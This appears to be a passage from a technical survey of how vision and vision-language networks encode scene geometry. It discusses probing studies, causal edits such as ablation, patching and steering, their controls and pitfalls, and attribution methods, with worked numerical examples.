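Perspective taking can also be tested within a single picture. Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *The 3D-PC*, from pictures that contain a camera and a ball. One task is to judge which of the two is closer to the viewer. Another is to judge whether the ball is visible from the camera's position, which requires perspective taking. They tested more than 300 networks, using linear probes or written questions. Nearly all the networks approached or exceeded human accuracy on depth order, but most were near chance on perspective taking, where people were almost perfect. After training on the perspective task, networks scored close to humans, but they fell back to chance on a version designed so that shortcuts would not work.

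This shows that, in the probed networks, information about which object is nearer isn't enough to determine whether there is a clear line of sight from another position. It is less clear that the networks lack the necessary geometry, because a weighted sum could not calculate whether anything stands between the camera and the ball, even from perfect coordinates for every object. The failure after further training is better evidence, since the whole network could adapt, yet what it learned still depended on the particular pictures.

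### Assembling two photographs

Some networks learn from 3D data to represent several photographs in one shared 3D space, and researchers can observe the process. DUSt3R takes two photographs of a scene and returns point maps for both in the coordinates of the first camera. An encoder processes each photograph separately, and a decoder made of successive blocks then exchanges information between them.

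Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, trained separate probes throughout the decoder to read point maps from patch tokens. Each probe was a five-layer nonlinear network, because linear probes gave no interpretable point maps. But each probe received only one token at a time, so it could not compute the camera's motion by comparing the photographs. Any information about the other view had to be in the token already. This makes the probe a much better test of what a token contains than a probe that mixes information between frames.

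The geometry of the first photograph was largely in place before the decoder began. The points of the second photograph started in the wrong place and moved towards the right one block by block. For two overlapping views of a hydrant, the rotation was correct after one block, and later blocks adjusted the scale and position. For similar-looking chairs seen from nearly opposite sides, the correct arrangement took several blocks to appear.

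Cross-attention layers, which let one photograph's tokens draw on the other's, move patches visible in both views towards their counterparts. This distorts the shape of the second view. Self-attention layers, which work within a photograph, then move the remaining patches with them and restore the shape. The researchers measured the error in shape separately from the camera's position by first aligning each estimated shape with the true one. Together, the self-attention layers removed an amount equal to 94 per cent of the decoder's initial error, while cross-attention added 11 per cent.

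The matches between the photographs also improve. The share within 16 pixels of the true point rose from 40 per cent to over 60 per cent in the first six blocks. Some attention units at first link patches that look alike, such as parts of two different chairs, and later link patches that show the same point. Stable Diffusion's features did not distinguish these two kinds of match for the chair legs.

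Stary and colleagues also looked for a single internal record of how the camera had moved. In one decoder block, four of the twelve attention units attend to the same few tokens for almost every patch, so those tokens might distribute such a record. Blocking this attention didn't impair the network's ability to place the second view. This rules out one likely location for the record, though it could still be elsewhere. The result also suggests that a network can arrange points in a common space by matching them and keeping neighbouring parts together, without a separate variable for the camera's position.

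Of the results on several photographs, the DUSt3R result comes closest to a structural map. The tokens of both photographs together encode positions in one space, and DUSt3R's own output stage reads these positions from the final tokens, so a researcher's probe is not the only thing that reads them. The probes on the earlier blocks are nonlinear, so their results don't show whether nearby positions have similar codes there. DUSt3R was also trained to produce correct point maps, so the result shows how a network can build such a map, but not that networks like DINOv2 build one without that training.

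### Surfaces behind other surfaces

A scene contains surfaces that its depth map leaves out, such as the wall behind a chair. In *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, Akola and Fouhey (2026) tested whether VGGT and WorldMirror, two networks trained to reconstruct scenes in 3D, contain information about these hidden surfaces. They used layered depth images, which list the depths of several surfaces along each line of sight. If the line passes through a chair at two metres and reaches the wall at six, the list begins with 2 and 6. They expanded the last layer of each network's depth decoder to produce four depths per pixel and trained only that layer.

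Predicting the average layered image gave a relative error of 0.319. The readout's error was 0.197 for VGGT and 0.167 for WorldMirror, reductions of 38 and 48 per cent. Akola and Fouhey describe this as halving the error, which is nearly true for WorldMirror but not for VGGT.

These scores cover the layered images as a whole, so part of the gain may come from the first surface, which both networks had already learned to estimate. Much of what lies behind furniture can also be predicted from what is visible around it. If the wall is visible on both sides of the chair, extending it as a flat surface gives a good estimate of the hidden part. A baseline that did this would be a stricter comparison than the average image. The experiment supports the claim that the decoder's features contain a marker for hidden surfaces that a single trained layer can read. Even a perfect result would consist of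 values attached to directions from one camera, like an ordinary depth map.

The researchers then trained a generator that takes the tokens of the given photographs and a new camera position, and predicts the tokens that VGGT or WorldMirror would compute for the view from that position. The network's own decoder turns the predicted tokens into a plausible depth map for the new view. The tokens are evidently well suited to this task, but the added generator learns how to change the viewpoint.

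### Viewing direction as a circle

The most detailed test of a single viewpoint variable is *Beyond the Training Cameras*, a preprint by Peize Ding. If objects shift across the image when the camera moves, a probe can predict the viewing direction from their positions. To remove this cue, Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. He adjusted the virtual camera's lens and orientation so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels. The viewing direction then affects only features such as the spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor.

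The angle α measures the horizontal viewing direction and is zero when the camera looks at the pair squarely. For each image, Ding averaged the tokens inside the red sphere to get a vector a and those inside the blue sphere to get b. He took the difference a − b and subtracted its average over all views along the same camera path. This removes whatever is constant for that path, such as the colours. The hypothesis was that the rest follows one formula in every scene:

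change in (a − b) ≈ w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α.

Here w₁ and w₂ are fixed lists of numbers. The formula gives w₁ at 0 degrees, w₂ at 90 degrees and −w₁ at 180 degrees, so the states trace a closed curve in the plane that these two lists span. This curve is the circular code for camera directions, possibly stretched. The test also predicts activations from the direction, as an encoding model does, which is more demanding than decoding the direction from the activations.

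Ding fitted the plane on 33 scenes, then measured how much of the variation along each path it explained in 8 other scenes. He also fitted linear readouts to predict α from a single image. The table shows both results for eight frozen networks. DiT-XL/2, PixArt-α and the two versions of Stable Diffusion generate images, while SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and captions. The last row shows a small nonlinear decoder given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

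| Network | Variation explained by the plane | Error near training cameras | Error far from training cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| PixArt-α | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| MAE | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
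| Measured outlines and shadows | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

In PixArt-α, the plane forms abruptly at the seventh of its 28 blocks. The plane depends on the relation between the spheres, since a plane fitted to one sphere's tokens alone explains only 5 per cent of the variation. When Ding shuffled the angles, the fit disappeared. The percentages above refer to variation along a camera path. When he kept the differences between scenes and used the tokens of both spheres side by side, the plane explained 14 per cent of the total variation.

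### Beyond the cameras used for fitting

Ding fitted the readouts on cameras moving along six circles and tested them on cameras moving along four ellipses. Some test cameras were close to a training camera, and others were at least half the distance between the spheres away from all of them. The last two columns of the table separate these cases, which ordinary test sets mix. Near the training cameras, the decoder of measured outlines and shadows was as accurate as the networks, so a probe's success there would not show whether the network encodes viewing direction or just a few facts about the picture. Far from them, the decoder's error rose to 63 degrees (random guessing gives 90), while the errors for seven of the eight networks stayed between 6 and 8 degrees.

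One would expect this if the features follow a regular code for direction that continues beyond the fitted examples, like the code that gives surfaces at three metres the right value even though the probe was not fitted to any at that distance. The features may also draw on cues that the rival decoder did not have, such as the pattern on the floor, so the comparison excludes only the measurements that decoder used. Ding similarly points out that any cue that varies with α in the same way in every scene would produce a plane, whether or not the network computes an angle.

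Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but extrapolates worst to views far from the training cameras, where MAE has the smallest error despite its weaker plane. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different layers, but they show that an orderly arrangement of states and an accurate readout are separate findings.

The good results also depend on the objects. Far from the training cameras, the readouts of PixArt-α and DINOv2 erred by at most 12 degrees when the lighting or colours changed, but by 68 and 55 degrees respectively when the objects were cylinders. The visible top of a cylinder is a useful cue near the training cameras, but it also changes with the camera's elevation, and every distant test view combined a direction with an elevation that was new for that direction. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar elevation from that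 of unfamiliar position. The cylinders' plane in PixArt-α still overlapped substantially with the spheres' plane, so part of the common arrangement remained even where the readout failed.

In the most realistic version, each scene contained two scanned household objects. The shared plane now explained at most 14 per cent of the variation in any network tested, and close to nothing in most. Instead, each pair of objects had its own plane. In PixArt-α, a pair's plane explained about a quarter of the variation along a new camera path around that pair. This is weak evidence of structure, because anything that changes smoothly as a camera circles an object and returns to its starting point has a component that follows cos α and sin α. Readouts fitted to one pair were accurate to within a few degrees near the camera positions used to fit them, but failed far from those positions.

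A single linear readout for all the scanned scenes still recovered viewing direction far from the training cameras, with an error of about 14 degrees in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 22 degrees in MAE, compared with 42 degrees for a readout from the measured outlines and shadows. So these two networks carry a marker of viewing direction that works across objects, although direction accounts for only a small part of how their tokens change. For the simple spheres, the evidence supports the stronger claim that there is a structural space for viewing direction. The same plane works for scenes that differ in size, spacing and lighting, and the relation between two viewing directions corresponds to the relation between their positions in the plane. This result covers only one variable of the scene, under conditions much simpler than a furnished room.

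### Changing the direction inside PixArt-α

Ding also edited the plane to test whether later processing depends on it. Before the edit, a decoder read α one block later with an error of about 7 degrees. Removing the differences along the plane from the spheres' tokens raised the error to 37 degrees. As a control, he removed six other directions that together contained at least as much variation. The error stayed below 9 degrees, although this edit disturbed the network's output almost four times as much. Later blocks evidently get much of their information about α through the plane. They also have another source, because the error after the plane was edited fell from 37 degrees to 13 by the last block.

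Writing a new direction into the plane was less successful. After an edit that should have turned the direction by 180 degrees, the direction decoded at the next block was about 90 degrees from both the old one and the new one. At later blocks, the decoded direction moved back towards the old one.

Ding then tried to turn the camera in generated pictures. PixArt-α first had to reproduce 16 renderings that it had not generated, and it did so faithfully for eight. While it regenerated these eight, Ding held the plane at the values for a direction 90 or 180 degrees away. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7 degrees. He also tried altering the developing picture until the readout gave the target direction. This could bring the readout within 10 degrees of the target, but the spheres only changed colour, and stronger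 edits damaged the floor and the lighting. The spheres received 42 per cent of the pressure to change, although they filled only 5 per cent of the picture, because the readout used only their tokens.

The plane therefore affects what later blocks encode about direction, at least at the spheres, but it doesn't control the viewpoint of the picture. A correspondence can affect later processing without having the role that its apparent content suggests. The floor, the shadows and the background also fix the viewpoint, and the edits to the plane didn't change their tokens. PixArt-α might encode the direction in those tokens too, in which case an edit confined to the spheres would make them conflict with the rest of the picture. Testing this would require changing the encoded direction everywhere at once and checking whether the perspective of the floor, the sizes of the spheres and their shadows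 all changed together.

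## Whether networks use the geometry that probes find

Ding's edits changed what later blocks of PixArt-α encoded but hardly moved the viewpoint of the finished picture. A test of whether a network uses the geometry that a probe finds therefore has to measure how an edit affects the output. The researcher changes an activation along the direction that the probe reads, leaves the rest of the activation alone, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the output changes as it would with a real change in depth.

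If the network doesn't run after the edit, the experiment tests only the probe, as when Zhou and colleagues projected activations before passing them to a frozen probe. The prediction also has to be specific, because almost any damage makes a network's output worse, while few edits would move one chair back by a metre and leave the rest of the room unchanged.

### Editing a single direction

The weights w of a linear probe define a direction among activations. Dividing w by its length gives a vector ŵ of length 1, and the dot product h·ŵ is how far an activation h extends in that direction. For example, if a token's activation is h = (2, 1, 5) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along ŵ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2.

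Ablation removes this component:

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ = (2, 1, 5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5).

Patching also removes the token's component along ŵ, but then adds the component of a token from another photograph. If that component is 7, the new token is (0.8, −0.6, 5) + 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 5, 5). Steering keeps the old component and adds a chosen amount α of the direction, h' = h + αŵ. With α = 1, the token becomes (2.6, 1.8, 5) and its component rises from 2 to 3.

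Researchers often edit whole activations instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual replacements as zeros, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation from a different input. The last is the most useful for testing what an activation represents, because researchers know how the two inputs differ and can predict the new output. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a related edit that swaps one concept for another. Researchers measure how strongly an activation contains the first concept, subtract that amount, and add the same amount of the second, so they don't have to choose the strength of the edit.

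### Comparing an edit with other edits

A large enough change in any direction will affect a network, so researchers compare the edit with control edits. Random directions are the simplest control, but a weak one, because tokens vary much more along some directions than others. If the depth direction accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in a token of 768 numbers, and a typical random direction accounts for 1/768, or 0.13 per cent, then ablating the depth direction changes the token almost 40 times as much (in squared distance), whatever that direction encodes. A variance-matched control removes other directions that together account for at least as much variation as the depth direction.

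*SteerCheck* (2026), which examines steering experiments, uses stricter controls as well as random directions. One control uses random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. Another is computed like the real direction, by averaging differences between paired examples, but with the sign of each difference chosen at random. This is meant to remove the link to the property while keeping the same data and method. The resulting direction can still overlap with the real one by chance, so the researcher has to measure the overlap.

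Editing other layers shows whether the effect depends on the layer where the probe found the information. Trying many layers and edit strengths will also turn up a few that work by luck. To guard against this, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chooses the layer and strength on one set of examples and keeps both fixed when testing on new ones.

### Moving objects in Stable Diffusion

The first well-known experiment of this kind on scene geometry used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which learned to generate pictures from text without any depth data. The model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, working on a compressed version of the picture. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, had it generate 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each. They discarded pictures that were corrupted or explicit, lacked depth (such as black-and-white comic art), or had no identifiable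 main object. They fitted probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

The pictures showed generated scenes, whose distances can't be measured, so the labels came from other networks. MiDaS estimated the relative inverse depth of each picture, and TRACER outlined its most eye-catching object. Chen and colleagues then fitted separate linear probes to each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step.

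At the last step, the probe on the trained network had an average depth error of 0.47 on the labels' relative scale, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on the same network with random weights. The outlines were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The trained network scored 0.85 and the randomised one at most 0.30. A probe on the separate network that translates between compressed pictures and pixels had a depth error of 0.84 even for the finished pictures, so depth was harder to read from that network.

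By step 5, when the picture still looked like noise, a probe could show the layout of a hotel room, while MiDaS failed on the picture until step 11. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because MiDaS was trained on clean photographs. Still, the result suggested that an edit would have to come early, before the layout was fixed.

For each edit, Chen and colleagues took the depth map of a finished 512-pixel-wide picture, shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally, and filled the gap with values from the map's edge. They then generated the picture again from the same prompt and noise. During the first three of the 15 steps, they adjusted the activations at every self-attention layer until the frozen probe decoded the shifted map from them. The remaining steps ran normally. Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 edits.

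MiDaS then estimated the depth in the new pictures. The median error between its estimates and the shifted maps was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. A similar edit to the object outlines, made over the first five steps, raised the median Dice score from 0.46 to 0.69.

This is a large effect. The probes had an average error of 0.53 even at step 5, so they captured the intended layout only roughly. Chen and colleagues compared the edited pictures with unedited ones, not with pictures edited at random to the same extent. This omission would matter more if the edits had only damaged the output, because a random edit is unlikely to place the depths where the researchers wanted them.

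The edit also changed parts of the activation that the probe does not read. With a linear probe, the gradient of the error at each token is a multiple of the probe's weight vector w, so plain gradient steps would change only the component the probe reads. But Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the change to each entry separately, so entries to which the probe gives almost no weight can change nearly as much as the others. Some of the edit's effect may have come from those entries.

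The labels are a further weakness, because MiDaS supplied the depth labels for training the probe and was also used to evaluate the result. If MiDaS wrongly labelled blurred regions as distant, the probe would learn to detect blur, and an edit that moved the blur would count as a success. A second depth estimator that makes different errors, or human judgements, would be a useful check.

More importantly for depth, these edits moved objects across the picture. A state that only marked each place as object or background could produce the same shift, since the experiment with outlines shows that editing that distinction is enough to move an object.

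In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the encoded distance. They copied an object's depth values to another part of the map and made the copy more distant step by step. A second object appeared there and seemed to move away as its encoded depth increased. In one example it also became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk its outline in the map to match perspective. In two other examples the object became blurred, as if out of focus. The blurring is better evidence than the shrinking, because a depth map does not specify blur. The researchers had to alter each map by hand, and they report examples without scores.

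### Effects that only a probe registers

Sanghavi made a more precise edit in ViT-B/16, the transformer that learned only to classify photographs, by removing the depth probe's direction. Before the edit, the probe at its best layer was off by 0.875 metres on average, compared with about 1.1 metres for a probe on the same network with random weights. Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction changed it by about 9 per cent at the input and by less than 2 per cent at the other layers in the published table.

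These figures are weak evidence that the network uses the direction, because they follow largely from the formula. After ablation, h'·w is zero, so the probe's estimate w·h' + b is just b for every patch in every photograph. The rise in error therefore depends on how good a guess the constant b is, not on how the network stores depth. Removing a random direction hardly affects the probe, because such a direction barely overlaps with w (typically by about 1/√768, or 4 per cent). Sanghavi also removed the probe's direction gradually and found that the error rose smoothly, as the formula predicts, since removing a share α leaves (1 − α)w·h + b. Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation shows only that the direction matters to the probe.

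The patching experiment is more informative, because the network runs after the edit. For 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced the depth component at one layer and measured the result with the probes of later layers. An edit at layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect at layer 9 and 18 per cent at layer 12. An edit at layer 1 kept 12 per cent at layer 2. Later layers therefore receive part of the edited information.

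Sanghavi concludes from the decay that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But each layer's probe measures depth along its own direction, so an edit could appear weaker at the next probe even if it passed through unchanged. Measuring the overlap between the directions would show how much of the decay this explains.

Neither experiment examined the classification. If a researcher made the tokens of a toy car in a photograph encode a greater distance, a network that uses depth to judge size should give more probability to "car" and less to "toy car", because an object that fills the same part of the image from farther away must be larger.

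A similar gap affects a study of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images or video. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) rendered scenes of simple coloured shapes. For each kind of object, such as a red cube, they averaged the activations over many scenes with random layouts. They then removed the directions that these averages span, and the remaining activations depended much more clearly on the object's position.

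One causal test used a probe for position, fitted to layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tokens of one object at a time were steered along a horizontal axis of the scene, and the probe's reading moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials. With a vector of the same length that the probe cannot detect, the reading moved in that direction in 29 of 60 trials, about what chance would give. Edits of −0.30, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.30 changed the reading by about −0.10, −0.06, 0.07 and 0.09.

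Wang and Gao take this as evidence that the model itself uses the direction. But they measured the effect with the probe, and the control vector, by construction, doesn't change the probe's output. A better test would steer the model's representation of the red cube to the left and ask the model whether the cube is to the left of the blue sphere.

They did examine the model's answers when they altered the scenes instead of the activations. Swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0 per cent of the answers about which of two objects was closer to a third, and swapping their positions changed 48.6 per cent. They conclude that the model relies too much on colour. But the questions identify objects by colour and shape, so after a colour swap the same question can refer to objects in different places, which can change the right answer.

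### Breaking the matches between photographs

Some experiments do measure the output. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, studied DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, which reconstruct a scene from several photographs. They looked for the fundamental matrix, a table F of nine numbers that relates two views. A point in the first photograph could lie at any distance along its line of sight, and this line of sight appears in the second photograph as a line. The matching point must be somewhere on that line, a condition that F expresses as

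x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the point in the two photographs.

None of the networks learned to output F, although VGGT did learn to output the camera positions and lens settings that determine it. Small nonlinear probes recovered F from all three networks, and linear probes recovered it with larger errors. In VGGT, the probes improved suddenly around layers 13 and 14. From about layer 10, some attention units already linked patches that show the same point in both photographs.

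The researchers then blocked attention in the units that matched points best. Versions of the test ranged from switching off a whole unit to blocking only the link between a patch and its true match. They calculated the resulting error from the network's own camera estimates. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, blocking the best units in the middle layers ruined these estimates, and blocking just four units in one layer of VGGT seriously damaged them. Blocking units in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. DUSt3R depended on its early decoder layers instead, and in the broader versions of the test 72 per cent of its outputs were not valid camera positions.

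Blocking only the exact matches did less harm, probably because neighbouring patches provide almost the same information. Bratulić and colleagues note that the units may also do other things that contribute to the effect.

The experiment is good evidence that these networks need to match points between photographs. It is weaker evidence that they use the fundamental matrix, because the edit removed the matches that the matrix could be computed from, without directly changing the state that the probe read. Units in the same layers that attend just as strongly but do not match points would be a closer control than random layers. A more specific test would redirect the attention to false matches that fit a different camera position and check whether the network then outputs that position.

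### Redirecting a robot's reach

The clearest case of a predicted change in output comes from robot models. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One part of each model processes the images and text, and a second part, the action expert, uses the resulting activations to produce the movement.

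Suppose an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The activations might tell the action expert how the objects are laid out, which object to take, or which place to reach for. To separate these possibilities, the researchers copied activations from a second run that differed from the first in a known way. Each possibility predicts a different pattern for the arm:

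| Second run | Copied state encodes the layout | Copied state encodes the object | Copied state encodes the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, banana requested | Arm goes right | Arm goes right | Arm stays left |
| Same scene, banana requested | Arm stays left | Arm goes right | Arm goes right |
| Objects swapped, apple requested | Arm goes right | Arm stays left | Arm goes right |

The score is how far the edit shifts the arm's path towards the path it would take to the other object, as a fraction of the distance between the two paths. If the paths are 30 centimetres apart and the edit shifts the arm 15 centimetres towards the other path, the score is 0.5.

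In MolmoBot, copying what the action expert receives from layer 24 alone gave an average score above 0.5 in the two comparisons where the target's place differed, and copying three neighbouring layers gave almost 0.7. When the layout and the requested object both changed but the target's place stayed the same, the score never exceeded 0.022 in any of the three models. So the action expert seems to receive the place to reach for. Copying only some of the tokens at these layers gave the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that the action expert received the layout and the object separately and computed the place from them.

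Edits inside the first part show how this information arises. In early layers, copying the token for "banana" sent the arm to wherever the banana was in the original scene, so the token carried the object's identity. In later layers, copying text tokens redirected the arm even when the two instructions were identical and only the scenes differed, so these tokens must have picked up information about the objects' positions.

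The researchers also tested the finding without copying anything. They trained a version of MolmoBot in which the action expert reads only layers 23 to 25 of 36. It succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original. They also made versions of the released model that each kept a single layer, and gave them the same further training. The version with layer 24 succeeded in 44.5 per cent of attempts and the one with layer 12 in 17.8 per cent.

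The copying experiments used 13 pairs of objects, two possible places, and only the first moment of each attempt. They also transferred whole activations instead of a direction that a probe had found, so they reveal little about the format of the representation. According to the paper, the state may be a coordinate or a plan for a particular movement.

### A used marker or a working resemblance

If editing a state changes the output in the way we would expect from the edit's content, the state is a used marker, meaning that it carries information about the scene and affects the output through that information. The robot experiment meets this standard for an object's location, and Chen's experiment meets it, with the reservations above, for the layout of a generated picture. Neither experiment shows that the state resembles what it represents.

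For surfaces at 1, 2 and 4 metres, the activations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in code A, and (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in code B. Only code A preserves the differences in depth, but in either code, replacing the state for 1 metre with the state for 4 metres would make a robot treat a near surface as a distant one. The robot experiment has only two places on the table, so it gives a single distance between states and no pattern of distances to compare.

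Graded edits do not settle the matter. A small change in the code can produce a small change in depth even when the code is arbitrary, because any later layer that takes a weighted sum will respond gradually to a gradual edit. The point halfway between the outer states of code B is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and applying the weights 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 metres. The halfway point in code A is 0.25, which also gives 2.5 metres.

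The codes differ in the states an edit passes through. Moving from 1 to 4 metres in code A passes through 0.2, the network's own state for 2 metres. In code B the straight path never comes near (0, 1, 0), so a unit that slows the robot down at 2 metres would never turn on. A convincing graded test would therefore check that the edited states match the network's states for real surfaces at intermediate depths, including depths that were missing when the researchers found the direction. It would also check that the effects of each distance appear together. In a generated picture, for example, an object that moves back should shrink, pass behind nearer objects and cast its shadow in a new place.

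An edit to a network's activations need not follow a straight path. In the circular code for camera directions, 0 degrees is (1, 0) and 180 degrees is (−1, 0). The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), which represents no direction, while the path around the circle passes through 90 degrees. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares curved and straight edits in several kinds of model, including one that generates video. Edits that followed the curve of the normal activations produced natural sequences of behaviour, while straight edits produced unnatural outputs.

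That result alone is not decisive, because visiting the states of code B in the order 1, 2 and 4 metres would also produce the right behaviours in the right order. The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers specified only the sequence of behaviour and searched for edits that would produce it. The edits they found followed the curve of the activations.

Wang and Gao's work on training bears more directly on whether resemblance helps. They added a penalty to the training of two vision-language models:

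E = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², with Wᵢⱼ = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2τ²).

xᵢ is the position of object i in the scene, hᵢ is its activation without the parts that identify the object, and τ sets what counts as near. With τ = 1, two objects one unit apart have a weight of 0.61, and two objects three units apart have a weight of 0.01. The penalty is therefore large when neighbouring objects have very different activations.

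Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B for 500 steps on simple synthetic scenes, with a penalty based on distances in the scene. The models then scored 35.6 and 42.4 per cent, respectively, on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about real videos. The same training gave 29.3 and 36.7 per cent without the penalty, and 28.7 and 36.5 per cent with a penalty based on distances in the image. This is close to the experiment that would separate true depth from height in the image, because the researchers improved the match with the scene and the match with the image separately, and only the match with the scene raised accuracy.

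The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried different penalty strengths on VSI-Bench itself and reported the ones that worked best. For InternVL3-8B, a penalty three times as strong as the best one left almost no gain, and at the highest setting both models did worse than without a penalty. The experiment also changed the models' weights, so it suggests that a network can benefit from a closer correspondence with the scene, but not that the original models relied on the correspondence they already had.

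### Edits outside the normal range

All these edits may produce activations that no photograph would. For example, distant surfaces usually have fine texture, so a token edited to encode "far" while it still encodes coarse texture might be unlike anything the network has processed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such unnatural activations are common across many methods, and mentions experiments that multiply the strength of a feature by up to 15. Some of these activations are harmless, but others, which the paper calls pernicious, can trigger processing that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

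An edit can break the output, but it can also have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Suppose the first entry of a token equals depth but no later layer reads it, while the second entry is always 0 in practice but would change the output if it were anything else. The natural tokens for depths of 2 and 4 are (2, 0) and (4, 0), and both give the same output. If a researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, replacing the first token's component in that direction with the second token's, the result is (3, 1). The second entry is no longer 0, so the output changes, and depth appears to control the output even though it never does in practice. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind, while Wu and colleagues dispute how often this happens.

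One can measure how unusual an edited activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for language-model research, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

where a is the edited activation, μ is the average normal activation, and Σ describes how the entries vary together. For a single number, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. The library flags anything above 2 by default. That limit suits a single number, but for 768 numbers with a normal distribution even ordinary activations lie about √768 ≈ 28 from the average. The limit therefore has to come from the distances of unedited activations.

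It also helps to copy activations from real inputs instead of constructing them. The robot experiments did this, although a copied token can still form an unusual combination with the tokens around it. The retrained version of MolmoBot avoids this problem because it contains no edited activations and still works with the few connections that the copying experiments picked out.

Chen's experiment is less protected against dormant pathways. Its last twelve steps ran without edits, so the network could have corrected odd activations, but a dormant pathway in the first three steps could still have moved the objects. A stricter version would generate a second picture with the shifted layout and patch only the depth component of its activations into those of the first.

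## What attribution maps can and cannot show

Researchers can also use an attribution map to show which parts of the photograph an output depends on, without changing the network's activations. The most important parts are usually brightest. For a depth estimate, the map may trace the outlines of cars and the edges of the road, so it is easy to mistake for a picture of the scene inside the network.

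### The depth of one pixel on a car

A depth network gives a number for every pixel, and each number has its own attribution map. Take a pixel on the door of a car 20 metres away. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the network finds the car's distance only from the edge between the dark shadow under the car and the sunlit road next to it. Let r be the brightness of that patch of road and s the brightness of the shadow, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network computes

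depth = 40 − 50(r − s),

but never returns less than 20 metres or more than 40. Without any contrast, it misses the car and gives the door the distance of the buildings behind it, 40 metres. In the photograph r is 0.9 and s is 0.1, so the estimate is 20 metres.

The oldest of the common methods, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced for image classifiers, computes the gradient, which is how much the output changes per small change in each pixel. Here the gradient is zero for both patches, because a slightly darker road would still leave plenty of contrast. The map is therefore dark at both patches, even though the network gets its information from them.

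Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image x', often plain black, to the photograph x. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. As the example photograph brightens from black, the contrast reaches 0.4 halfway along the path, and the gradient is zero from there on. The average gradient is therefore −25 for the road and 25 for the shadow. The road scores 0.9 × (−25) = −22.5 and the shadow 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. Together they give −20, the difference between the estimate for the photograph and the 40 metres for a black image.

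The network uses only the difference between the road patch and the shadow, but the road is now much brighter on the map because of the choice of baseline. With a white baseline, the road scores 2.5 and the shadow −22.5.

Occlusion covers one region at a time and measures the change in the output. A black square over the road removes the road's contrast with the shadow and changes the door's estimated distance to 40 metres. A black square over the shadow doesn't change the estimate, but a road-coloured square there would change it as much as covering the road did.

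Grad-CAM uses the grids of responses Aₖ in a late layer, normally the last convolutional one. It averages the gradient of the output over each grid to get a weight wₖ, then computes

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

For a classifier, setting an attribution map's negative values to zero leaves the evidence in favour of a class. For a depth estimate, the same step would delete all the evidence that lowers the estimated distance to the car. The map's grid is also coarse. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a study of hand signs, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too large to separate the fingers. The shadow line under a distant car can be thinner than one cell.

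### A bright patch of road

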